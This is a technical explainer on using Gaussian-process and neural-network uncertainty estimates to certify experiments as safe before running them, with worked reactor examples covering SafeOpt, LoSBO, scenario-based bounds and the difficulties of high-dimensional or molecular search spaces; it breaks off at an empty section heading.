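# Neural-network uncertainty estimates as safety certifiers for high-dimensional experiments

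## What it means to certify an experiment as safe

Safe experimentation is the problem of choosing which experiments to run when some could do damage and nobody knows beforehand which ones. It comes up in tuning engines and robots, running chemical processes and testing drug candidates, and a computer program now often makes the choice. Such a program needs a certifier, which is a rule that labels an experiment safe before anyone runs it. A certificate is the "safe" label together with the stated probability of error and the assumptions behind that probability.

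The standard certifier uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model with proofs about how far its predictions can err. Gaussian processes suit problems with a handful of numerical settings but struggle with molecules, genetic sequences and long laboratory protocols, for which neural networks are the usual tool. Neural networks can also estimate their own errors, but it is much less clear whether those estimates can support a certificate.

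Certifying experiments as safe is a practical matter because AI systems now generate hypotheses and experiments. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a closed-loop laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden where an AI system designs experiments on brewer's yeast and interprets the results with minimal human intervention. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that a Google system already discards potentially unsafe hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that becomes stricter when its estimate of harm is uncertain.

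### The proposal loop

Take a laboratory that wants a higher yield from a reaction that gives off heat. An experiment x is a list of settings: feed rate, coolant temperature, amount of catalyst, running time. The reactor must stay at or below 150 °C. The constraint function g, the unknown quantity that decides safety, is then the margin to the limit:

g(x) = 150 − (peak temperature of experiment x, in °C).

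An experiment x is safe when its safety margin g(x) is at least 0. If the temperature limit is 150 °C, a run that peaks at 142 °C has a margin of 8 degrees and is safe, while a run that peaks at 153 °C has a margin of −3 degrees and is unsafe.

Other definitions of g work too, as long as the sign is right. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024) uses 1 − exp((ψ − ψ_max)/λ) for a high-pressure fluid system, where ψ is the measured pressure, ψ_max is the highest pressure the system can take and λ is a scale. The value is 0 at the limit, approaches 1 far below it and drops steeply above it. Like the temperature margin, it changes gradually, so a model can learn from safe runs alone that the limit is getting close. A model can't learn this from safe runs labeled only "overheated" or "did not overheat", because they all have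 the same label.

The laboratory begins with a few settings it knows to be safe. A surrogate, which is a model fitted to past results, predicts g for untried settings and estimates its own error. The certifier uses each prediction to pass or refuse an experiment, and the experiments that currently pass make up the safe set. A search rule picks one of them, usually because it might give a high yield or because its result would improve the surrogate. The laboratory runs it, measures the yield and the peak temperature, adds both to the data and refits the surrogate. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) describes the same cycle for a company that tests molecules on patients and wants few of the molecules to have side effects. In some systems a generator proposes an experiment first and the certifier then checks it,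 but the certifier's task is the same.

Many limits, such as a maximum feed rate, need no certifier because a program can check them by arithmetic before the run. Peak temperature does need one, because it can be known only by doing the run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) gives a reactor temperature as its example of a safety constraint and distinguishes safe optimisation from constrained optimisation. Constrained optimisation requires only the final recommendation to respect the limit, so earlier trials may break it, while safe optimisation requires every trial to respect it. Some methods fall in between and allow a fixed number of failures. Constrained optimisation is good enough for a simulated reactor, where overheating wastes only computer time.

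### Error bars and where they come from

For each experiment, the surrogate gives a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), the usual size of its error. The standard deviation reflects both epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge and shrinks as data accumulate, and noise, the scatter that remains when someone repeats the same experiment. In molecular work, noise arises when laboratories measure binding strength under different assay conditions, while epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data on the relevant molecules or a model with too little capacity (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*).

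A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to fit several models that all agree with the past data and see how much they disagree about a new case. Simeone and Romano (2025) describe this approach in detail in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*. Suppose five models predict margins of 4, 7, 8, 9 and 12 degrees for a new reactor run. Their average, 8, is the prediction μ, and their variance, 6.8, represents the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Suppose repeated runs at the same settings also scatter with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, a variance of 2.25. The variances add up to about 9, so σ is about 3 degrees. A few more runs at nearby settings would bring the five predictions closer together, but the 1.5-degree scatter would remain however many runs were done.

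σ has to include the noise if the reactor itself behaves differently from run to run, because that variation can push a run over the limit. Thermometer error alone doesn't belong in the safety decision, since it affects the measurements but not the reactor's temperature. The example assumes that the reactor varies, so g here means the margin of the run actually made.

Disagreement between models is also only a proxy for ignorance. Five models that share a mistaken assumption can agree closely and all be wrong, so Simeone and Romano treat disagreement as a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only when the model is well specified.

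### From a prediction to a decision

The usual test compares a pessimistic estimate of g with zero. An experiment passes if

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0,

where β sets the number of standard deviations of caution. With β = 2, the run above has a lower bound of 8 − 2 × 3 = 2 degrees and passes. With β = 3 the lower bound is −1 and the certifier refuses it. Now take a run with a predicted margin of 20 degrees and a σ of 12, because it lies far from anything the laboratory has tried. With β = 2 its lower bound is −4. The certifier refuses it although its predicted temperature is 12 degrees lower than that of the run that passed.

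A refusal therefore means that there is too little evidence to certify the experiment, which may still be safe. Results from neighbouring settings can reduce σ and bring a refused experiment into the safe set later, which is how a cautious search makes progress. As β grows without limit, only the settings known to be safe at the start remain in the safe set, and the laboratory learns nothing new.

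If the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution with the stated σ, an experiment that only just passes has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe at β = 2 and a 0.13% chance at β = 3. Both figures depend heavily on that assumption. Theory gives values of β for Gaussian processes under explicit assumptions, but Stenger and colleagues find that most practical applications set it to a constant such as 2 or 3. They judge that this often invalidates the guarantee but still produces usefully cautious behaviour. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) concludes that such implementations lose all their theoretical protection in practice.

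### Four promises that are easy to confuse

People mean very different things when they call a certifier "95% safe". The table applies each meaning, with a tolerated rate of 5%, to a campaign of 100 experiments.

| Promise | Statement | Unsafe runs among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole campaign | With probability 95%, no experiment is unsafe | None in at least 95% of campaigns; no limit in the others |
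| Each experiment | Every experiment is safe with probability at least 95% | Up to 5 on average, sometimes more |
| Share of experiments | At most 5% of the experiments run are unsafe | Never more than 5 |
| Held-out calibration | 95% of held-out true values fall inside their intervals | No limit |

The whole-campaign promise is the natural choice when a single failure would destroy the reactor. It is usually a uniform guarantee, a single statement that holds for every experiment and every round at once with probability 1 − δ, where δ is 0.05 here. This limits how often campaigns go wrong, but not how badly. If the surrogate underestimates the temperature everywhere, a campaign that goes wrong could contain dozens of unsafe runs.

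A per-experiment guarantee is far weaker than one for the whole campaign. If each of 100 runs carries an independent 5% risk, the chance of having no accidents is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. At the 2.3% risk that corresponds to two standard deviations, it is still only about 10%. Zimmer and colleagues prove that the risk of a whole campaign of N steps is at most δ if the risk of each step is at most δ/N. (Their steps are short sequences of measurements, but the arithmetic is the same for single runs.) For 100 experiments and δ = 0.05, that means a risk of 0.05% per run, which raises β from 2 to about 3.3. The reactor run with a margin of 8 and a σ of 3 would then fail the test. The proof doesn't require the runs to be independent, but it does require the surrogate's stated uncertainty to be correct, which is in doubt when the surrogate is a neural network.

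Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024) point out in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* that their safety level of 97.7% applies to an experiment drawn at random and independently. A search rule picks experiments deliberately, and these may be riskier. In the reactor, high yields may go with high temperatures, so a search for yield will tend to favour settings where the surrogate has underestimated the temperature. In the paper's tests, the share of safe experiments sometimes fell slightly below 97.7% but stayed above 95%.

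Zhang and colleagues instead require the share of unsafe experiments to be at most α. When the laboratory can measure g without noise, their method meets this requirement with certainty and without any assumption about the shape of g. With noisy measurements, it does so with probability 1 − δ. A cap of 5 unsafe runs in 100 is firmer than an average of 5. If each run had an independent 5% risk, about 38% of 100-run campaigns would have six or more unsafe runs. But the cap still permits five unsafe runs in every campaign, and a run at 151 °C counts the same as one at 250 °C. That may be tolerable when an unsafe run spoils a batch, but not when it bursts the vessel.

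Machine-learning papers most often report held-out calibration. The researcher fits the surrogate to part of the data and checks its coverage on the rest, which is the share of true values that fall inside the surrogate's intervals. Conformal methods turn this check into a proven marginal guarantee, which holds on average over experiments drawn from a given distribution. Neither the check nor the guarantee extends to experiments drawn differently, and a campaign to find better settings than any in its records will eventually leave the original distribution.

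*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested several methods on seven engineering datasets. One was a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement contributes to σ. Its 95% intervals covered 96% of the true values on test cases resembling the training data, but only 60% on cases beyond the training range or from a different operating regime. In a campaign of 100 reactor runs under an equally severe shift, about 40 peak temperatures would lie outside their intervals. How many of those runs overheated would depend on whether the temperatures were above or below their intervals and on how close to the limit the search was working, neither of which the 96% figure measures.

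### Ranking experiments and certifying them

A surrogate can rank experiments by risk if it puts them in the right order, but to certify them it must also estimate the size of its errors correctly. Suppose the true σ of every reactor run is twice the stated one. Sorting the runs by either σ gives the same order. But the run with a margin of 8 and a stated σ of 3 passes at β = 2 with a lower bound of 2, when its true σ of 6 gives a lower bound of −4 and the run should fail.

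Neural networks often fail in this way. In the cases where the ensemble of Lawal and colleagues covered only 60%, its intervals still tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets (1 would be a perfect ordering). *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports a milder case in predicting how cells respond to drugs with unfamiliar chemical structures. Average error rose steadily with predicted uncertainty, but intervals of two standard deviations covered 89% of the true values instead of the 95% expected from a normal distribution. If the misses fall evenly on both sides, an experiment that barely passes at β = 2 has a risk of about 5.5% instead of 2.3%.

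One ability can improve while the other gets worse. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained ensembles of ten networks to predict the energies of molecules, then tested them on higher-energy arrangements of the same molecules. The ranking of errors improved because the large errors stood out more. But the calibration error, which compares the stated variance with the actual squared error, grew about fourfold for networks trained only on the most accurate data and about sevenfold for networks first trained on approximate data that is easier to produce.

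Lawal and colleagues note that multiplying every σ by a correction factor fitted to errors in the new region could restore coverage without changing the order. For a certifier this is circular, because measuring those errors means running the experiments it was supposed to vet. A factor fitted to familiar data is available in advance, but the one that Tolloso and colleagues tried did not repair the calibration at higher energies. A good ranking can still help a chemist decide which proposals to look at first, but it does not show where the line between safe and unsafe falls.

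### Hazards outside the model

Even a correct certificate covers only the quantity g that someone chose to model. In the reactor, g is the peak temperature. A run can stay at 140 °C and still build up dangerous pressure or give off a toxic gas. If the thermometer sits near the wall, g describes only the temperature there and misses a hot spot in the middle. A search for higher yield can therefore select runs with hazards that the constraints leave out.

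The laboratory can add a constraint function for each hazard it can identify and measure, and run an experiment only if it passes every test. The error probabilities add up, so with three constraints, each guaranteed over the whole campaign at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one guarantee fails is up to 15%. Keeping the total to 5% means allowing each constraint about 1.7%, which requires a larger β in every test and makes the safe set smaller.

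## How a Gaussian process certifies experiments, and what the proof assumes

To apply the test μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0, the laboratory needs a prediction μ(x), a standard deviation σ(x) and a value of β. A Gaussian process gives formulas for μ and σ, and a theorem gives β if the laboratory can say beforehand how rough the constraint function g is. The theory assumes that g is fixed, so the same settings always give the same margin and noise affects only the measurement. If the reactor varies from run to run, the theorem covers only its underlying margin, so the laboratory has to keep an extra allowance for the variation.

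### The kernel and the posterior

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, it usually gives every experiment the same predicted margin and the same standard deviation. Its kernel k(x, x′) states how closely the margins of two experiments go together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where s² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which margins stay similar. With a length-scale of 5 °C for the coolant, two runs whose coolant temperatures differ by 1 °C have a correlation of 0.98. At a difference of 15 °C the correlation is 0.01, so one run carries almost no information about the other.

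After some experiments with measured margins y, the updated prediction and variance (the posterior) are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of past experiments, k(x) contains those between x and each past experiment, I is the identity matrix and λ is the noise variance. These formulas assume a prior mean of zero. The prediction is a weighted sum of past margins.

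As long as the kernel stays fixed, σ depends on where the laboratory has measured but not on the margins it found, because those margins do not appear in the formula for the variance. If a run comes out 20 degrees hotter than predicted, μ changes, but σ shrinks around that run by the same amount as if the result had matched the prediction.

### SafeOpt step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). In their version, the function being maximised must itself stay above a limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) gives each constraint its own function, so the reactor's yield and its temperature margin can have separate models. This later version works as follows.

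1. The laboratory supplies an initial safe set of one or more experiments that it knows to be safe.
2. For every candidate, the program computes the interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ and intersects it with the candidate's earlier intervals. Lower bounds can therefore only rise, and upper bounds can only fall.
3. The program enlarges the safe set. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast g can change per unit of distance. A candidate joins if some experiment already in the set has a lower bound of at least L times the distance between them. Suppose the lower bound is 6 degrees at a feed rate of 2 litres per minute, and L is 20 degrees per litre per minute. Every feed rate within 0.3 litres per minute then joins.
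4. It marks the expanders. These are safe experiments that could bring a new candidate into the set if their margin turned out to be as high as the upper bound allows.
5. It marks the maximisers, the safe experiments whose upper bound on yield is no lower than the best lower bound on yield in the set.
6. The laboratory runs the expander or maximiser with the widest interval. The program updates both models with the result and returns to step 2.

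Step 3 can also use the simpler test from the reactor example, which admits any candidate whose own lower bound is at least 0. Sui and colleagues mention this variant, and *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) dropped the Lipschitz constant.

The safety proof is by induction. The initial experiments are safe by assumption. If every experiment in the current set is safe and every interval contains the true value of g, then every experiment added to the set is safe too. With probability at least 1 − δ, no run in the campaign breaks the limit, and after a finite number of rounds the program finds an experiment within a chosen tolerance of the best one it can safely reach.

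If an unsafe region separates two safe ones, SafeOpt stays in the region where it started, even if the other contains much better experiments. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps by monitoring a robot during each trial and switching to a backup controller before the robot fails. This works only for experiments that someone can interrupt, so it may suit a reactor that an operator can cool in time, but not a drug injection, which can't be undone.

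Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from electrical spinal cord stimulation in injured rats, where a poor electrode configuration can be painful. A standard Gaussian-process search without safety constraints soon chose configurations below the safety limit, while SafeOpt did so very rarely. However, they had fitted the kernel to 351 stimulations, and a laboratory starting a campaign doesn't have such data.

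### The error bound and the roughness of g

The proof rests on one inequality,

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x),

which has to hold for every experiment and every round at once with probability 1 − δ. Because this guarantee is uniform, it also covers the experiments that a search picks for their high yield. While the inequality holds, the surrogate underestimates their peak temperature by at most βσ.

When measurements are free of noise, β can be the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm of g, as Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser (2024) recall in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression*. This norm measures how large and how rough a function is relative to the kernel. For a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale and prior variance of 1, a function that falls from 2 to 0 over a distance of 1 has a norm of at least about 2.5. The minimum rises to 4.3 if the fall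 happens over a distance of 0.5, and to 8.1 over 0.25. Assuming that the norm is at most B therefore means assuming a limit on how steep g can be.

Noise adds a second term. For normally distributed noise with variance λ, one of the bounds that Molodchyk and colleagues list is

β = B + √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The determinant grows as the laboratory collects informative measurements, and the last term grows as the tolerated failure probability δ shrinks.

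### One measurement, worked through

If the laboratory has made one noiseless measurement, a margin of 2 at x = 0, the formulas with the same kernel give μ(x) = 2 exp(−x²/2) and σ(x) = √(1 − exp(−x²)). The table shows the lower bound at several distances for two values of B.

| Distance from the tested run | μ | σ | Lower bound, B = 3 | Lower bound, B = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
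| 0.3 | 1.91 | 0.29 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.02 | −1.63 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 | −1.17 | −3.56 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −2.98 | −5.98 |

With B = 3 the safe set extends to about 0.6 on either side of the tested run, and with B = 6 to about 0.32. The difference comes only from the assumption about roughness, since the measurement is the same in both cases.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives a tighter bound for noise-free data. It replaces B with √(B² − ‖μ‖²), because the measured data already account for part of the norm. Here the norm of μ is 2, so β falls from 3 to 2.24 and the safe set extends to a distance of 0.77 from the tested run. No valid rule could extend it further with the same information, because some function with a norm of 3 equals 2 at the tested run and 0 at that distance. The common shortcut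 of setting β = 2 certifies everything up to a distance of 0.83, where g could be as low as −2.6 if the true norm were 6.

If δ is 0.05, measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises β from 3 to about 6.3 and reduces the reach from 0.6 to 0.29. The formula in the original SafeOpt paper is far more cautious. With noise that never exceeds 0.1, it gives a margin of about 136 standard deviations after one measurement. Even the tested run then fails the lower-bound test, so people who wanted to run experiments chose a smaller number.

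Molodchyk and colleagues tighten the bound by separating the error caused by noise from the error caused by missing data. In the same example, their formula gives a reach of 0.53. But the guarantee holds for each experiment separately, not for all of them at once. They also leave to future work the mathematical setting that other proofs use when experiments are chosen based on earlier results.

### Far from the data

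At a distance of 3 from the tested run, the prediction has fallen to 0.02 and σ is almost exactly 1. Both barely change further out, because the Gaussian process has returned to its prior. The lower bound there is about −B, so the certifier rejects every experiment. Nobody has to foresee a strange proposal or recognise it as strange, because the certifier rejects any experiment that is unlike everything the laboratory has tried.

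If a neural network replaces the Gaussian process, its error bars must also grow as experiments become less familiar, until they outweigh even a very favourable prediction.

The return to the prior protects the laboratory only if the prior fails the test. Stenger and colleagues recommend, for Bayesian optimisation in general, rescaling measurements to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a laboratory does this with five safe starting runs whose margins are 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 degrees. The prior then has a mean of 22 degrees and a standard deviation of about 1.6 degrees. Far from all data, the lower bound at β = 3 is about 17 degrees, so the program certifies the entire space. For a safety constraint, the laboratory should instead fix the prior in degrees and either set its mean at or below the limit or make its standard deviation large enough for the test to fail.

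The length-scale matters just as much. If the laboratory uses a length-scale of 4 when the right one is 1, the safe set in the worked example reaches 2.4 instead of 0.6. But a function with a norm of 3 under the right kernel can be unsafe just beyond 0.77.

### What happens when β is a guess

SafeOpt's theorem does not cover a program that sets β to 2, 3 or 4 by habit. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues measured the consequences in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They first tested the error bound alone on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, using 10,000 noisy datasets for each. With β = 2, the function left its error bounds at one or more points in 27% of the datasets on average. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, so the shortcut worked well for some functions and very badly for others, and a laboratory can't know in advance which kind it has.

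They then ran SafeOpt itself, again on 100 functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 times on each. In the last three rows of the table, SafeOpt computed β from theory with δ = 0.01 and a different norm bound in each row. Performance is where the best experiment found falls on a scale from the safety limit (0%) to the true optimum (100%).

| Choice of β | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Performance |
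|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Computed, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Computed, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Computed, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With the correct norm, the theorem's guarantee holds, but almost a third of the runs never started. With a norm bound set to a quarter of the correct value, the average violation rate still looks acceptable, but the rate on the worst function is 13 times the guaranteed maximum of 1%. Both results are for smooth functions of a single variable, with the right kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant.

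Next they gave the program a length-scale four times too long and left everything else correct. Roughly one run in ten broke the limit. (The paper gives 12.57% for all runs and 9.43% for the worst function. An average cannot be higher than the worst case, so the two figures are inconsistent.) A length-scale that was too short slowed the search.

Experimenters can't tune β by trial and error in a real campaign, because they would learn that a value is too small from an accident, and SafeOpt is meant for settings where even one accident is unacceptable.

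### A norm that nobody can measure

To compute β from theory, the laboratory needs the norm bound B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical bound. Some describe the norm as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but does not let a chemist determine whether the temperature margin has a norm of 3 or 30.

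Data cannot show that B is large enough either, because the norm of the fitted curve through noiseless measurements is only a lower limit on the norm of g. In the worked example the fitted curve's norm is 2, but the true norm could be 3, 6 or 600, because g could have a narrow spike between the tested points. Choosing a very large B to be safe stalls the search. If the kernel is too smooth for g, the norm may be infinite, and then no value of B is large enough.

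Wenzel and colleagues partly solve this problem by sampling the function on finer and finer grids, tracking how the norm of the fitted curve grows, and extrapolating to its limit. A second version of the method estimates an upper bound instead. The theory behind both requires g to be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and it does not cover the squared-exponential kernel. More importantly, the method needs noise-free measurements at points that are all safe to sample. This suits a controller whose output a computer can calculate at will, but in a reactor it would mean running the experiments that need certifying.

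Most work therefore still assumes that B is known. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this assumption for robots and other systems with unknown dynamics. It argues that some such assumption is necessary because no policy can be certified without structural knowledge. This is correct, since past results alone never rule out a sudden drop in safety just beyond the last tested point. The practical issue is whether the people responsible for the experiment can judge if the assumption holds.

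### LoSBO: a slope limit instead of a norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety assumptions an engineer can at least discuss. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, changes only the way SafeOpt builds its safe set. A candidate x joins if a past experiment x′ with measured margin y satisfies

y − E − L·d(x′, x) ≥ 0,

where E is the largest possible measurement error, L is the Lipschitz constant and d is the distance between the two experiments. The proof takes one line. The true margin at x′ is at least y − E, and g can fall by at most L·d on the way to x. If E and L are valid, every experiment is safe with certainty, and no δ is needed.

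The Gaussian process still chooses which safe experiment to run next, but it no longer decides what is safe. A bad kernel or a poorly chosen β can slow the search but cannot cause an accident. Since the proof doesn't involve the surrogate, a neural network could choose the experiments instead under the same guarantee.

In the tests on 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs and reached a performance of 90.9%, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which a laboratory couldn't do because it doesn't know the true function. Estimating L from data would require experiments that would themselves have to be safe.

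In the worked example, a norm of 3 implies a slope of at most 3 per unit of distance. LoSBO with L = 3 then reaches about 0.67, slightly further than the basic Gaussian-process test, which reaches 0.6. With measurement errors of up to 0.1, LoSBO still reaches 0.63.

Unlike the Gaussian process, LoSBO cannot combine evidence from different experiments. Suppose the laboratory has noiseless margins of 2 at two experiments 2 units apart. Between them, LoSBO certifies only the first 0.67 units from each experiment, leaving a gap in the middle. The Gaussian process with B = 3 certifies the midpoint, with a lower bound of about 0.36, because a function that dipped below zero between the two experiments would be rougher than B allows. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best reachable experiment, although Fiedler and colleagues saw no case in which LoSBO got stuck.

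Whether L is easier to justify than B depends on the experiment. A limit in degrees per litre per minute has a physical meaning, and a chemist can try to derive one from the heat the reaction releases. But reactions that give off heat can run away, and near that point a small change in feed rate can raise the peak temperature sharply. L has to cover the steepest stretch the search might enter, even if all the runs so far lie on a gentle slope.

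### Scenario-based bounds

Other methods replace some of the assumptions with simulation. The scenario approach, an established tool in control engineering, draws many random cases from a model, finds a bound that holds for all of them, and calculates how likely a new case from the same model is to break it.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) apply the approach to measurement noise in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*. The usual proofs require noise whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, and most also assume the same noise level everywhere. Their method needs only a program that generates realistic noise. In each round it draws noise values and uses the largest as the bound for that round's measurement. With a single function, a permitted 10% chance of exceeding the bound, and 99.9% confidence, the first round takes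 71 draws and the hundredth takes 158. The bounds then go into a new formula for β.

In a simulated test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting, the standard method broke the safety limit and the new one did not. The comparison favored the new method, because the standard one assumed a noise level of 0.00001 when the real noise was far larger. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 rounds without a violation. It still assumes the norm of g is known, so it removes only the smaller of the two difficulties.

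*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) uses the scenario approach to replace the norm itself. The user specifies a distribution over functions, each built from chosen basic shapes with random weights. The program draws functions from this distribution, adjusts each to agree with the measurements up to simulated noise, and takes the lowest and highest values at every candidate as the error bounds. The shapes may include jumps, which a smooth kernel handles badly.

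For one constraint on a grid of 1,000 candidates, the classical theory requires 21,338 functions to reach a 10% error probability with 99.9% confidence, although only 41 of them determined the bounds in the example. A refinement that counts these decisive functions after the draw needed 674 functions, or 1,877 including earlier attempts. On a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motorised arm has to keep a rod upright, the method tuned two controller settings over 20 rounds without breaking a limit.

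This guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's in two ways. First, it applies to each round separately, and the experiments tolerate a 10% error probability per round. If the risks are added up, keeping the total for a 20-round campaign to 5% would require 0.25% per round, and so many more sampled functions. Second, the proof assumes that the true g is one more draw from the adjusted distribution. If a user leaves sharp drops out of that distribution, the bounds will be too narrow and the user will get no warning. Tokmak and colleagues list robustness to such mistakes as future work, along with scaling to larger problems. Their pendulum test needed a grid of 10,201 candidates for only two settings, and a third setting at the same spacing would require about a million.

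## What changes when the space of experiments is very large

The worked example in the previous section had a single setting, and the certified region reached about 0.6 on either side of the tested run. The formulas depend only on the distance between experiments, so with more settings the same measurement certifies a ball of radius 0.6. Suppose each setting runs from 0 to 1 and the length-scale is still 1. A ball in the middle of the space of experiments then covers almost all of it when there are two settings, but at most about one millionth of it when there are 20.

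### Distances, grids and computing time

| Settings | Share of the cube that one run certifies | Typical distance between two random experiments | Grid points at 10 values per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.6 | 100 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.7 | 1,000 |
| 10 | At most 1.5% | 1.3 | 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | At most 0.0001% | 1.8 | 10²⁰ |

LoSBO certifies only experiments within a fixed distance of a tested run, so with a margin of 2 it would need more than 100,000 runs to cover the 20-dimensional cube. A Gaussian process can combine evidence from several runs, but only if they are close enough to be correlated. Typical distances grow with the square root of the number of settings, as Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) explain in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*. With 24 settings and a length-scale of 0.5, two random experiments lie about four length-scales apart and have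 a correlation of 0.0003. Even with 5,000 points spread evenly over such a space, the model would be indistinguishable from one in which every experiment is independent of the others.

SafeOpt also needs a finite list of candidates, usually a grid. Finding the expanders, under the definition Tokmak and colleagues give, means checking each safe candidate against every candidate outside the safe set. With 20 settings and 10 values for each, a computer checking a billion candidates per second would need about 3,000 years to go through the grid once. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues consider SafeOpt difficult to apply with more than three settings (*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, 2019).

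Shortening the list of candidates doesn't help. If the program scatters a million random candidates over the 20-dimensional cube, on average no more than one lies within 0.6 of the tested run. With 1,000 candidates, there is at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any is that close. The safe set then has no nearby candidates to add, even if every candidate is safe.

Large spaces require more data, which makes the exact formulas for μ and σ slower to compute. The formulas require inverting the matrix K, and the work grows with the cube of the number of past experiments, so going from 1,000 experiments to 20,000 multiplies it by 8,000. Updating an earlier solution takes less computation, but the work per update still grows with the square of the number of experiments, and Kirschner and colleagues put the practical limit at a few thousand steps.

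Approximate formulas are faster, but the error bound in the previous section is for the exact ones, so an approximation needs its own proof. A certifier could instead discard old results. In *BO-Arena*, a benchmark of search methods, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) fitted the Gaussian process to only the last 100 results in searches of about 20,000 evaluations, and it performed about as well as a far more complicated approximation. With noise-free data and a fixed kernel, the bound remains valid whichever results the certifier keeps, but σ grows again in regions whose results it discards, so the safe set shrinks there as the search moves on.

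### Experiments without coordinates

A peptide is a chain of amino acids, and the 20 standard amino acids can form 20³², or about 4 × 10⁴¹, peptides of length 32. Unlike reactor settings, which are numbers, peptides have no natural axes along which to measure distance, and neither do other molecules or written protocols. Which experiments count as "nearby" therefore depends on how the laboratory represents them, as Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) point out in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*.

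A Gaussian process can work without coordinates because experiments enter its formulas only through the kernel, which can be any measure of similarity that never produces a negative variance. In the worked example, with a margin of 2 at the tested run and a norm bound of 3, an untested experiment passes if its similarity to the tested one is at least 0.83.

Molecules are often represented by a fingerprint, a list of bits that record which small substructures a molecule contains. The Tanimoto kernel divides the number of substructures that two molecules share by the number that occur in either. Suppose the tested molecule has 40 substructures and a new one has 38. If they share 36, the similarity is 36/42, or 0.86, and the certifier accepts the new molecule. If they share 34, it is 34/44, or 0.77, and the certifier rejects the new molecule.

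String kernels do the same for sequences by comparing short stretches. A peptide of length 32 contains 30 overlapping triples of amino acids. If the triples are all different, replacing one amino acid in the middle changes three of them and leaves a similarity of 0.9, which is high enough to certify the new peptide. Two replacements far apart leave 0.8, which is too low. A single test therefore certifies close variants of the tested peptide and almost nothing else, as in the cube.

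Both kernels fail if they leave out something that matters for safety. Many fingerprints omit the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, so they give mirror-image molecules identical bits, although the body can respond to the two very differently. Once the laboratory has tested one molecule without noise, the Gaussian process assigns its mirror image the same margin and a σ of 0. Similarly, a kernel that compares protocols by counting words can't distinguish "add acid to water" from "add water to acid", although the second can make the mixture boil and spatter.

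### When a guarantee survives an embedding

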